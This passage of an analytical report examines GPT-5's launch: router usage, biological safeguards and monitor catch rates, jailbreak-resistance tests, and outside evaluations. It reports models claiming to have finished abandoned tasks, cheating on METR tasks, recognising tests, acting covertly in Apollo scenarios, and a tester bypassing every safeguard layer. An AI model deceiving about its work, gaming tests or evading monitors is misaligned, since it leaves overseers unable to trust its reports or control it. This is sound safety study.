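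The router's share of the increase is unclear because Altman did not separate automatic switches from messages that people deliberately sent to GPT-5 Thinking. Free users could choose that model only once a day, and few had chosen a reasoning model before, so automatic switching probably explains most of the rise on the free plan. Plus users could choose it much more freely, and some may have done so out of curiosity about the new model or because the router's failure on launch day had made them distrust automatic switching.

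The timing makes the figures a less reliable guide to normal use. OpenAI had finished the rollout only about a day earlier, and it doubled the limits for Plus and Team that weekend. Curiosity may have raised the numbers, while the slower arrival of full reasoning on the free plan may have lowered them. Altman was also using the figures to justify higher limits, and he expected use of reasoning to "greatly increase over time" rather than stay at 7%.

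### Turning the percentages into people

The usually cited figure for ChatGPT in August 2025 is 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million in March. According to Samaa TV, it covers every plan, including business and education. Taking 7% of it gives 49 million, but that is too high as a daily figure because Altman's percentage refers to people who used ChatGPT on a given day, and far fewer people use it daily than weekly.

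*After the ChatGPT Moment*, an analysis of AI adoption published by the research group Epoch AI, has the closest daily figure. It put daily users at 160 million in March 2025, or 32% of the 500 million weekly users. If the proportion was the same in August, about 224 million people used ChatGPT each day.

Epoch AI reported 20 million paying users in April, or 4% of weekly users at the time. At the same share, 700 million weekly users would include 28 million paying ones. About 5 million of those used business products, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), which leaves roughly 23 million individual subscribers. Most were probably on Plus, since Pro cost ten times as much, so the estimate below treats them all as Plus users.

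Paying users probably opened ChatGPT more often than free users, but OpenAI gave no figure. The table therefore shows two extremes. In the first, paying users were no more likely than anyone else to use ChatGPT on a given day. In the second, all of them used it daily.

| Estimate for one day in August 2025 | Paying users as active as others | All paying users active daily |
|---|---|---|
| Users on all plans | 224 million | 224 million |
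| Free users | 215 million | 196 million |
| Free users reaching a reasoning model (7%) | 15 million | 14 million |
| Plus users | 7 million | 23 million |
| Plus users reaching a reasoning model (24%) | 2 million | 5.5 million |
| Total reaching a reasoning model | 17 million | 19 million |

So about 14 to 15 million free users reached a reasoning model each day, compared with no more than about 2 million before the launch. This estimate depends heavily on the March ratio of daily to weekly users. If 27% of weekly users were active each day in August, the free figure would be about 12 million, and if 37% were, it would be about 17 million. It is also unclear whether OpenAI counted people without accounts as free users. If it did, fewer people were eligible for GPT-5 than the weekly total suggests.

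Free users account for at least three quarters of the increase in both columns. The percentage rose by 17 points among Plus users and just over six points among free users, but there were so many more free users that the smaller rise added far more people.

Over a week, the number of different free users who reached a reasoning model would have been about 14 or 15 million if the same people had done so every day, and around 100 million if a completely different group had done so each day. Neither extreme is realistic, but the range is consistent with Platformer's prediction that tens of millions of people would encounter a reasoning model for the first time through GPT-5.

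### How many messages went to the reasoning model

OpenAI reported 2.5 billion prompts a day in July, according to Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT answers 2.5bn user prompts every day* (2025), and more than 3 billion in early August. Divided among 224 million daily users, that is 11 to 13 messages per user per day. Free users could send GPT-5 ten messages in five hours, so someone who spread that many messages over the day would rarely have reached the limit. People who used ChatGPT for long tasks in one sitting would often have reached it, and GPT-5 mini would then have answered their remaining questions.

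Altman's percentages limit how large a share of messages could have gone to the reasoning model, though they don't give the exact share. On a given day, 93% of free users got no reasoned answers. For the reasoning model to have answered half of all free messages, the other 7% would have had to send, on average, more than 13 times as many messages per person as the rest, and all those messages would have had to go to the reasoning model.

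A more realistic case gives a much smaller share. Suppose the 7% sent three times as many messages as other free users, and a quarter of those messages went to the reasoning model. The model would then have answered just under 5% of free messages. If each of the 15 million got only two answers a day from the reasoning model, the total would be 30 million, or about 1% of all messages ChatGPT received.

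The share was probably low partly because people often used ChatGPT for tasks that tend to need little reasoning. In a 2025 study of its consumer plans, OpenAI found that practical guidance made up 28.3% of use, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. A fast model can usually handle a polite email or a question about how long to boil an egg. But these categories also include hard requests, such as practical guidance on whether to refinance a mortgage, which could easily require several steps of calculation. The study therefore doesn't show how many messages needed reasoning.

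OpenAI didn't publish how many messages needed reasoning, so neither a low share of messages nor the rise in users is enough to judge the router.

OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as having thinking built in and being available to everyone. This was true for people with accounts in the sense that the router might now send any message to a reasoning model without their asking. But most free users got only fast answers on a typical day. OpenAI told paying users that they could ensure a reasoned answer by selecting GPT-5 Thinking or by asking for careful thought in the prompt. Free users who suspected that the router had made a mistake could send one message a day directly to the reasoning model. After that, they could only rephrase the question and hope that the router would send it there.

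## Safety tests and safeguards for a release to everyone

ChatGPT could now send any message to either of GPT-5's two main models, so both had to be safe enough for everyone. OpenAI ran more tests on the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, than on the fast model, gpt-5-main, which answered most questions. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking for its ability to help with weapons and hacking, invited outside groups to test it, and added monitors. On some of its tests, gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o.

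### Why OpenAI treated the reasoning model as High capability

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI must then put extra safeguards in place before releasing the model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could give such help, though it judged the model to be "on the cusp". It applied the safeguards anyway, mainly to prepare for more capable versions.

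In the biology tests, gpt-5-thinking performed about as well as o3. It scored one percentage point higher than o3 on questions about what had gone wrong in unpublished laboratory procedures, but o3 scored highest on a multiple-choice test of the practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also found the two models about equal. They scored 41.4% and 42.0% on its virology test, while human experts scored 22.6% on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

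GPT-5 therefore added little to the help OpenAI's best models could already give someone planning a biological attack. The larger change was that everyone with an account could now use a model similar in ability to o3, which OpenAI had sold to paying customers without treating it as High capability.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complaining that OpenAI tested GPT-5 less rigorously than its weaker gpt-oss models. OpenAI had trained a special version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology. For GPT-5, it tested a version without the usual refusals but did not train one specially for biology. Mowshowitz understood the reason, since anyone can retrain a downloaded model but ChatGPT's users cannot retrain GPT-5. He still wanted OpenAI to run the test. It would not have changed the decision to apply the safeguards, but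 it would have given a better idea of how much harm they had to prevent.

GPT-5 was the second product to get these biological safeguards, after ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is dated 17 July, three weeks before GPT-5's release. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* reported that Pro, Plus and Team users would get the agent first. OpenAI therefore used the safeguards with paying customers before relying on them for free users too. It did not describe this as a trial, and cost may explain the order, since an agent that works through long tasks is expensive to offer for free.

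In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological risks, praised OpenAI's decision to classify the agent as High without definitive evidence as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. But *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post on the same release, argued that OpenAI should say whether its protection against theft of the model met its own High standard. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI listed access controls, hardened infrastructure and monitoring, but again did not say whether they met that standard.

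### The biological safeguards and the models they covered

OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning, because making a biological weapon involves many difficult steps. It designed the safeguards to make the model refuse dangerous requests, intercept any dangerous help the model still gave, and identify people who kept asking.

OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking to refuse all help with weaponisation and never to give detailed, actionable help on "dual-use" topics, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. On difficult prompts written by testers with relevant PhDs, the model avoided unsafe answers 92.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for o3 and 93.6% for the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini.

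Two automated monitors then checked the user's messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final answer. A fast classifier decided whether the conversation concerned biology, and if so, a reasoning model judged whether the answer was safe to show. OpenAI had built both monitors for ChatGPT agent and did not test them again for GPT-5. In the earlier tests, the classifier recognised 96% of biology conversations. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard set of examples. About a third of what it flagged there was harmless, but OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous content.

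The model's training failed on 7.9% of the testers' prompts. If the classifier caught 96% of those and the second monitor caught 83.8% of what reached it, together they would stop about 80%, and roughly 1.5% of all the testers' prompts would still get a harmful answer. The real share could be higher, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model's training might also get past the monitors. It could also be lower, because OpenAI chose the monitor's examples partly from cases that an earlier version had missed.

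Someone who keeps trying will eventually get past a filter that misses 1.5% of attempts, so OpenAI also took action against accounts. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, looked for and banned users trying to create one. In extreme cases, OpenAI might notify the police. Mowshowitz thought these defences would work fairly well if failed attempts got users flagged and those users could not easily open unlimited new accounts. The second condition is harder to meet in a free release, because a banned user can open another account without paying. OpenAI said it had measures against people who used several accounts, but did not report how often those measures worked.

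The monitors and account checks covered all conversations with gpt-5-thinking, including its extended Pro version, and with gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI did not list gpt-5-main, the fast model, so the router's choice of model also determined whether these monitors checked the answer.

This arrangement can reasonably be defended because the fast model replaced GPT-4o, which OpenAI had offered to everyone without High safeguards, and a less capable model can provide less help with dangerous tasks. But the arrangement made it harder to detect someone asking dangerous questions over several weeks, because the biological account checks would have covered only the questions that reached a reasoning model. OpenAI's general enforcement of its usage policies may have caught the rest.

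The fast models stayed outside the High category for nine months. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model to receive High safeguards, for cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. In August, OpenAI replaced it with two versions of GPT-5.6 and treated both as High in the same areas, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). By then, even the default model on the Free plan had these safeguards.

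### Safe-completions

OpenAI also changed how it trained its models to handle risky requests. Its earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then answer fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could fail. The model o3 supplied hazardous technical details when the request sounded like an engineering problem, but refused when the researchers asked for the same details in more suspicious words.

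Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to judge the answer instead of the request. If someone asks how car thieves work, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods, but not instructions that would make a theft easier. If the person has clearly said they intend harm, the model should refuse to give even the overview.

Training has two stages. The model first learns from examples that reason through OpenAI's written policy and then choose a full answer, a limited one, or a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second stage, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for each:

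r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how safe it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The two scores are multiplied, so the model cannot make up for a seriously unsafe answer by being more helpful. For example, detailed instructions for stealing a car might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview that also explains how owners can protect their cars might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

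Yuan and colleagues compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, using another model to grade four answers to each prompt. On prompts with unclear intent, gpt-5-thinking was safer by nine percentage points, and on malicious prompts it was safer by ten. Its unsafe answers were also less serious. On biology prompts, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On a separate sample about illegal behaviour, human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of gpt-5-thinking's answers safe and 85% of o3's.

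The two models differ in much more than this training, so the researchers also trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in training method. Safe-completions made answers to ambiguous prompts safer. They made answers to malicious prompts more helpful, for instance by suggesting legal alternatives, but not safer overall. Much of the ten-point improvement over o3 on malicious prompts therefore probably comes from GPT-5's other advantages.

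Yuan and colleagues did not test gpt-5-main, the fast model that answered most messages. OpenAI used safe-completions for all the GPT-5 models, but the first stage of the method teaches a model to reason through the policy before answering, and a fast model can do little or no such reasoning. The paper's results are therefore good evidence about the model that answered the harder messages, but weaker evidence about gpt-5-main.

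### Factual errors and deception

OpenAI tested the factual accuracy of its fast model, gpt-5-main, and its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web access on. A grading model, also with web access, broke each answer into claims and checked them for errors. OpenAI found that the share of claims containing an error was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. Because each percentage is relative to a different older model, the two figures do not show how much more accurate gpt-5-thinking was than gpt-5-main.

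On HealthBench Hard, a test of difficult health conversations, GPT-4o scored 0%, gpt-5-main 25.5%, o3 31.6% and gpt-5-thinking 46.2%. Free users who had relied on GPT-4o could expect better answers from either new model, but subscribers who had taken such questions to o3 could expect better answers only if the router chose gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model.

OpenAI compared deception only between the reasoning models. By deception it meant an answer that misrepresented what the model had done or thought, such as a claim to have finished a task that it had abandoned. The company had trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. It then tested the model with similar problems:

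| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers in coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove | 17% | 47% |
| Deceptive answers when web tools were broken | 11% | 61% |
| Deceptive answers to questions about a missing image | 9% | 87% |
| Unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined to answer | 53% | 44% |

Mowshowitz asked whether this was "training on the test", since OpenAI had trained the model on the same kinds of situation. He doubted that the honesty would carry over to other kinds. The much smaller improvement in the last row somewhat supports his doubt, because that row comes from a public test with a wider range of questions.

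OpenAI also measured deception more broadly by running a monitor over the chains of thought in a large set of conversations typical of real use. The monitor flagged about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8% of o3's. In a validation set, 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. These errors can't easily explain a drop of more than half unless they differed greatly between the two models.

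The card gives no such figure for gpt-5-main, which has no comparable chain of thought to inspect. OpenAI acknowledged that models without reasoning might deceive users in similar ways and that this would be much harder to study. On a typical day, most free users reached only gpt-5-main, and OpenAI knew less about its honesty than about the reasoning model's.

### Resistance to misuse and the fast model's regressions

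The two models differed most in how well they resisted attempts to trick them. In a test called StrongReject, OpenAI combined forbidden requests with known techniques for getting around a model's refusals. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Subject of the request | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
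| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.9% |

The fast model, gpt-5-main, gave an unsafe answer about 13 times as often as the reasoning model on requests about non-violent crime, and about 50 times as often on requests about violence. OpenAI fairly described gpt-5-main as close to parity with GPT-4o.

A harder test used long conversations modelled on real ones in which earlier models had done badly. gpt-5-main handled requests for illegal help better than GPT-4o did, an improvement OpenAI credited to safe-completions, but it did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual content and judged the violations to be low in severity. gpt-5-main also got worse at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. OpenAI promised improvements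 in all three areas but did not delay the launch for them.

Eight weeks after OpenAI had singled out sexually exploitative content and threatening hate speech as problems, it had largely fixed only the first. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, compares the default fast model of 15 August with an update of 3 October. The share of acceptable answers rose from 78.5% to 91.0% for sexually exploitative content, but only from 78.0% to 79.1% for threatening hate speech. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use would have been far lower.

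The same addendum reports that the August model often gave unacceptable answers in conversations about mental distress and emotional dependence. The launch tests had not measured this fault, which OpenAI found later by writing new tests and running them on that model.

### Early tests on real traffic

Before the launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests in which some users got GPT-5's fast model, gpt-5-main, while others kept GPT-4o. It wanted to know whether the new model was less sycophantic, after having to withdraw an update for that fault in the spring. In a random sample of responses, sycophancy was 69% less common in gpt-5-main's responses to free users and 75% less common in its responses to paid users.

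These tests were a small-scale form of staged access. OpenAI gave part of the public a new model, measured a known problem and then released the model to everyone. The results also agreed well with OpenAI's laboratory tests, in which gpt-5-main's sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts was 0.052, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. The reasoning model scored 0.040 on the fixed prompts, but OpenAI gave no result for it from real traffic.

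OpenAI called the live results preliminary and did not say how many people took part or for how long. Sample size matters most for rare faults. If a new model halves the rate of some bad behaviour, a developer needs to see about 24 cases with the old model and 12 with the new one before the difference is twice its standard error. That means grading about 480 responses from each model if the behaviour occurs in one in 20 of the old model's responses, and about 240,000 from each if it occurs in one in 10,000.

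For the next version, OpenAI warned in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that its A/B tests were relatively small and the bad responses it was looking for were extremely rare, so its estimates had wide error bars. It continued measuring after launch to get more precise estimates.

### Outside evaluations

OpenAI reported that more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on its testing campaigns, an average of about 12 hours each. The passage Mowshowitz copied at launch gave 9,000 hours, so the company evidently revised the figure later.

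The most detailed outside assessment came from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. It had access to gpt-5-thinking for three weeks, and OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning in some of the tests. METR asked whether the model could speed up AI research more than tenfold, survive and spread on its own outside human control, or sabotage its developer's work and hide its abilities from evaluators. According to OpenAI's summary in the card, METR concluded that all of these were unlikely and would probably remain so after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

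The argument rested mainly on how long a task the model could complete. METR gives AI agents software tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR estimated this "time horizon" at 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval of 65 minutes to four and a half hours. For success 80% of the time, the horizon was 26 minutes. According to Mowshowitz, METR would not start to worry until the 50% horizon approached 40 hours or the 80% horizon approached 8 hours. GPT-5 was so far below those levels that even a large measurement error would not have changed the conclusion.

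A model could also score low on purpose. An automated review of 789 test runs found no clear evidence of this, but people who read GPT-5's reasoning saw that it sometimes realised it was being tested and changed its approach. Once it correctly named the METR task it was working on. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) added that the organisation's monitoring had found many cases of the model cheating on tasks. METR believed GPT-5 was far from able to strategically fake the results without detection.

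METR's confidence was based partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. For example, OpenAI told METR that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning and knew of no evidence against METR's results. These answers gave METR more information than it had in earlier evaluations, but outsiders cannot verify them.

METR also pointed out that its evaluation came too late to prevent the dangers it was studying. A model that could sabotage its developer or be stolen is already dangerous before its release. METR's conclusions therefore depend little on the size of the launch. Whether ten thousand people or 700 million use a model in ChatGPT hardly affects whether it could automate AI research inside OpenAI. METR gave good grounds for thinking that GPT-5 would not cause a catastrophe of this kind, but it did not set out to measure the everyday harms that grow with the number of users.

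Its reassurance also didn't last long. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported that a later OpenAI model, tested in June 2026, had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered its test unreliable at the higher figure, but even the lower figure was about five times GPT-5's.

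Other evaluators mostly found gpt-5-thinking safer than o3, or no more dangerous. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, ran it through more than 180 simulated situations meant to tempt it into covert or deceptive actions. It acted that way about 4% of the time, compared with about 8% for o3. The rate depended on how strongly the instructions stressed the model's goal. In a test where keeping honest records would hinder that goal, gpt-5-thinking acted covertly 3.4% of the time when the goal was mild and 20.7% when the testers told it the goal was its only measure of success. Apollo also found that the model often reasoned about what the testers wanted, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

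Pattern Labs, a security company, set the model 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In a blind test, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing compared the two models' answers about planning violence, and judged gpt-5-thinking safer 65% of the time. Outside testers found ways around the safeguards. One of these evaded every layer, and OpenAI said it was patching that one.

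### Testing two models and releasing a system

All of these groups examined gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also tested the fast model but scored the two separately, while ChatGPT users got a mixture of both.

If the router's choice has nothing to do with which prompts each model gets wrong, the failure rate of the whole system is

F = p × f₁ + (1 − p) × f₀

where p is the share of messages that go to the reasoning model, and f₁ and f₀ are the failure rates of the reasoning and fast models. For disguised requests about non-violent crime, f₁ was 0.5% and f₀ was 6.6%. If the router sent 5% of such requests to the reasoning model, the system would fail on 6.3% of them, the same as GPT-4o. If it sent 95%, the system would fail on 0.8%. To match o3's rate of 1.5%, it would have had to send about 84%. OpenAI did not publish p for these requests or any others.

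The real rate could even fall outside the range between the two models' rates. If, out of 1,000 requests, the reasoning model fails on 5 and the fast model fails on a different 66, a router that always picked the wrong model would produce 71 failures, and one that always picked the right model would produce none. Both extremes are unlikely, but a router that chooses mainly by complexity could easily send short, simple-looking harmful requests to the model that handles them less safely.

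How much this matters depends on which model people used before. gpt-5-main did better than GPT-4o on factual accuracy and health, so GPT-4o users probably gained in those areas however the router behaved. It did worse on threatening hate speech, so the system would have done worse there the more messages gpt-5-main answered. People who had chosen o3 for everything faced the most uncertainty, because automatic switching could send their questions to a model with weaker results in most of these tests.

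One of OpenAI's three groups of outside testing campaigns took place inside ChatGPT, and the company wrote that it had tested its system "end-to-end directly in the final product". This testing should have exposed any major failure in how the parts worked together. However, the system card gives no failure rate for conversations where the router chose the model, and no results for conversations where one model took over from the other.

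Similarly, OpenAI did not repeat its general safety tests on the extended Pro version because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking a strong proxy. It did measure the Pro version's biological capabilities. Mowshowitz argued that tests for severe risks should use the Pro version wherever there is no time pressure, because it shows the most the system can do.

The GPT-5.1 system card, from November 2025, still scored the models separately, even though "Auto" mode continued to choose between them. OpenAI's later methods partly address this problem. The *GPT-5.5* system card estimates how often the model would produce forbidden content on a sample resembling real traffic, as OpenAI had done for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This gives a more realistic rate than a set of hard cases, but a model's failure rate on all traffic can differ from its rate on the messages a router would send it.

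By August 2026, OpenAI was running its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, to reflect "the vast majority of usage". It ran its tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest setting. This is sensible when nobody knows how much reasoning a given message will get. If OpenAI had tested GPT-5 this way in 2025, its safety case would have relied mainly on the weaker scores of gpt-5-main.

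OpenAI also came to see model choice as a safeguard. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, it listed "routing to specific safer models" as a step it could take if measurements after launch showed too many bad responses in sensitive conversations. It had begun such routing with GPT-5 in September 2025.

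## How sensitive conversations were sent to other models

On 2 September 2025, less than four weeks after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI announced a second use for the router, which until then had moved messages that seemed hard. According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the router would soon also move some messages that seemed sensitive, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like gpt-5-thinking. It would do this whichever model the user had selected.

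### The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's reasons

One week earlier, Matthew and Maria Raine had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The seven claims in Raine and Raine's *Complaint* (2025) include wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. According to Fortune (2025), the family also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but did not end them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI had technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If these allegations are right, OpenAI could recognise a dangerous conversation but had no automatic response to it. Sending the conversation to a more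 careful model is one such response, and is milder than ending it.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) summarises its defence, which is that the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing", Bloomberg's Rachel Metz reported. He objected in particular to the argument that Adam had broken ChatGPT's terms by using it as OpenAI had programmed it to work. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still respond badly at other times.

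In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case. Eight state attorneys general brought separate suits in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

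OpenAI's September post did not mention the Raines, and said the work was already under way. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they spend longer on the context of a conversation before they answer, and because its tests had found that they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. OpenAI had trained them with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through written safety rules.

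The launch results partly support this choice, since gpt-5-thinking resisted disguised harmful requests far better than gpt-5-main. But someone in despair is rarely trying to trick the model, and the harder task is to recognise that a remark is worrying.

### What happened to a sensitive message

OpenAI began testing the system in the last weekend of September, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025). Suppose a Plus subscriber was using GPT-4o to draft a eulogy and wrote that life no longer seemed worth living. If the system detected distress in that message, a version of GPT-5 answered it. Each switch applied to a single message, so the next message, about the order of the paragraphs, went back to GPT-4o unless the system detected distress there too. The subscriber could learn of the switch only by asking.

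OpenAI disclosed little about the detector. On 2 September, it gave acute distress as an example of what would trigger it. By the end of the month, Nick Turley was describing the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", in a statement that Willison reproduced. This description is much broader and could cover the eulogy itself.

It was also unclear which model handled these conversations. Bellan named gpt-5-thinking, while Turley mentioned either a reasoning model or a GPT-5 model designed for them. Users found a model that OpenAI had not announced, "gpt-5-chat-safety", in the technical data attached to ChatGPT's replies. The Decoder reported that a second unannounced model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", seemed to answer requests that might be illegal.

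In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025), a ChatGPT user, tried to work out what triggered the switch by examining 48 exchanges with a ChatGPT persona named Nexus. The selected model answered a plain request to distil the previous reply, but gpt-5-chat-safety answered when Lex praised the reply and addressed Nexus by name before making the same request. Questions about how the persona differed from the underlying model also triggered a switch.

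This is decent evidence that harmless messages could set off the detector. But it comes from one user, one persona and a pair of prompts that differed in two ways, so it doesn't establish how often this happened or whether the praise or the name was responsible. Lex also accused OpenAI of contradicting its own policy by rerouting conversations that didn't involve acute distress. That charge is weaker, because the September post gave acute distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation.

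### The dispute over switching without consent

Many of the people who objected had deliberately chosen GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed at GPT-5's launch and then restored for subscribers. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and a model picker that had become "UI theater". Users could not turn the routing off.

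A subscriber started a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, and wrote that the company's support staff had confirmed the test. The subscriber could no longer keep a chat on GPT-4o despite paying for it, and found that the more restricted replacement disrupted ongoing projects. In another thread, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user asked OpenAI to disclose what triggers the switch, explain in ChatGPT's interface when a chat might not stay on GPT-4o, and let subscribers lock a conversation to that model.

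Turley answered that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's replies to follow the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. Bellan also quotes him as saying the company wanted to "learn from real-world use before a wider rollout". OpenAI was therefore releasing a safeguard in stages, much as it had often done with models. But the people in this test had not volunteered, and many discovered it only when the tone of a reply changed.

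OpenAI had a reasonable case for refusing an opt-out. A person who relies heavily on GPT-4o for comfort may be the first to turn the safeguard off, and may also be among those who need it most. The lack of a visible label is harder to defend, because a neutral note naming the model would have carried little risk. A label might make a distressed person feel that ChatGPT had flagged them as a problem, but OpenAI did not make that argument.

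On 14 October, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports that he promised to relax the restrictions in most cases, now that the company had new tools and had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". One of those tools addressed the complaint that OpenAI was treating adults like children. An OpenAI document from the same month describes it as a system the company was building to predict whether a user was under 18, so that it could direct minors to a more protected version of ChatGPT. Neither measure let adults refuse to be switched to another model. The argument over GPT-4o no longer had any practical effect after 13 February 2026, when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT.

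### From reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant

Reasoning models handled these conversations only briefly. On 3 October 2025, about a week after the test began, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, and reported that it now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on questions showing distress. OpenAI said that, for speed, the router would send such conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning.

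After this change, users who had chosen GPT-4o were still moved to another model, but a different one than before. On Auto, a distressed message would now go to the fast model, even if it was complicated enough that it would otherwise have gone to the reasoning model. Users who had selected a reasoning model kept it.

WIRED reported in December 2025 that routing to reasoning models was ending because of a newer fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant. According to an October note from OpenAI, the company had stopped sending most distressed messages to reasoning models that month. The note covered only distress, so the two reports can both be true if other kinds of sensitive messages continued to go to reasoning models until December, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. October is the better date for the change to distressed messages because OpenAI's note is the more specific source on them.

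### How many people showed signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how common these conversations were. The table converts its percentages into counts, using the August 2025 figures of 700 million weekly users and 3 billion daily messages.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Messages per day |
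|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 0.01% | 300,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.05 million | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.05 million | 0.03% | 900,000 |

If ChatGPT had grown to 800 million weekly users by October, each estimate of the number of people would be about a seventh higher. The categories overlap, so the total at 700 million users is between 1.05 million and 2.6 million people a week. For the suicide figures, OpenAI counted users only if they showed explicit signs of planning or intent, but it also counted messages with implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

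These are possible signs, not diagnoses, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some users with suicidal thoughts. OpenAI also warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events could substantially change the estimates.

At most 900 in every million messages fall into the three categories, and this rarity helps explain the complaints about needless switching. Suppose a detector recognised 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 0.5% of all others. Per million messages, it would make 810 correct switches and about 5,000 mistaken ones, so about six out of seven switches would be unnecessary. Someone sending 12 messages a day would experience a mistaken switch about every 17 days, and someone chatting affectionately with a persona would probably experience many more.

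Those error rates are invented, because OpenAI did not publish the real ones. It did acknowledge the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. It compared its measurements to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is very accurate.

### How OpenAI measured the improvement

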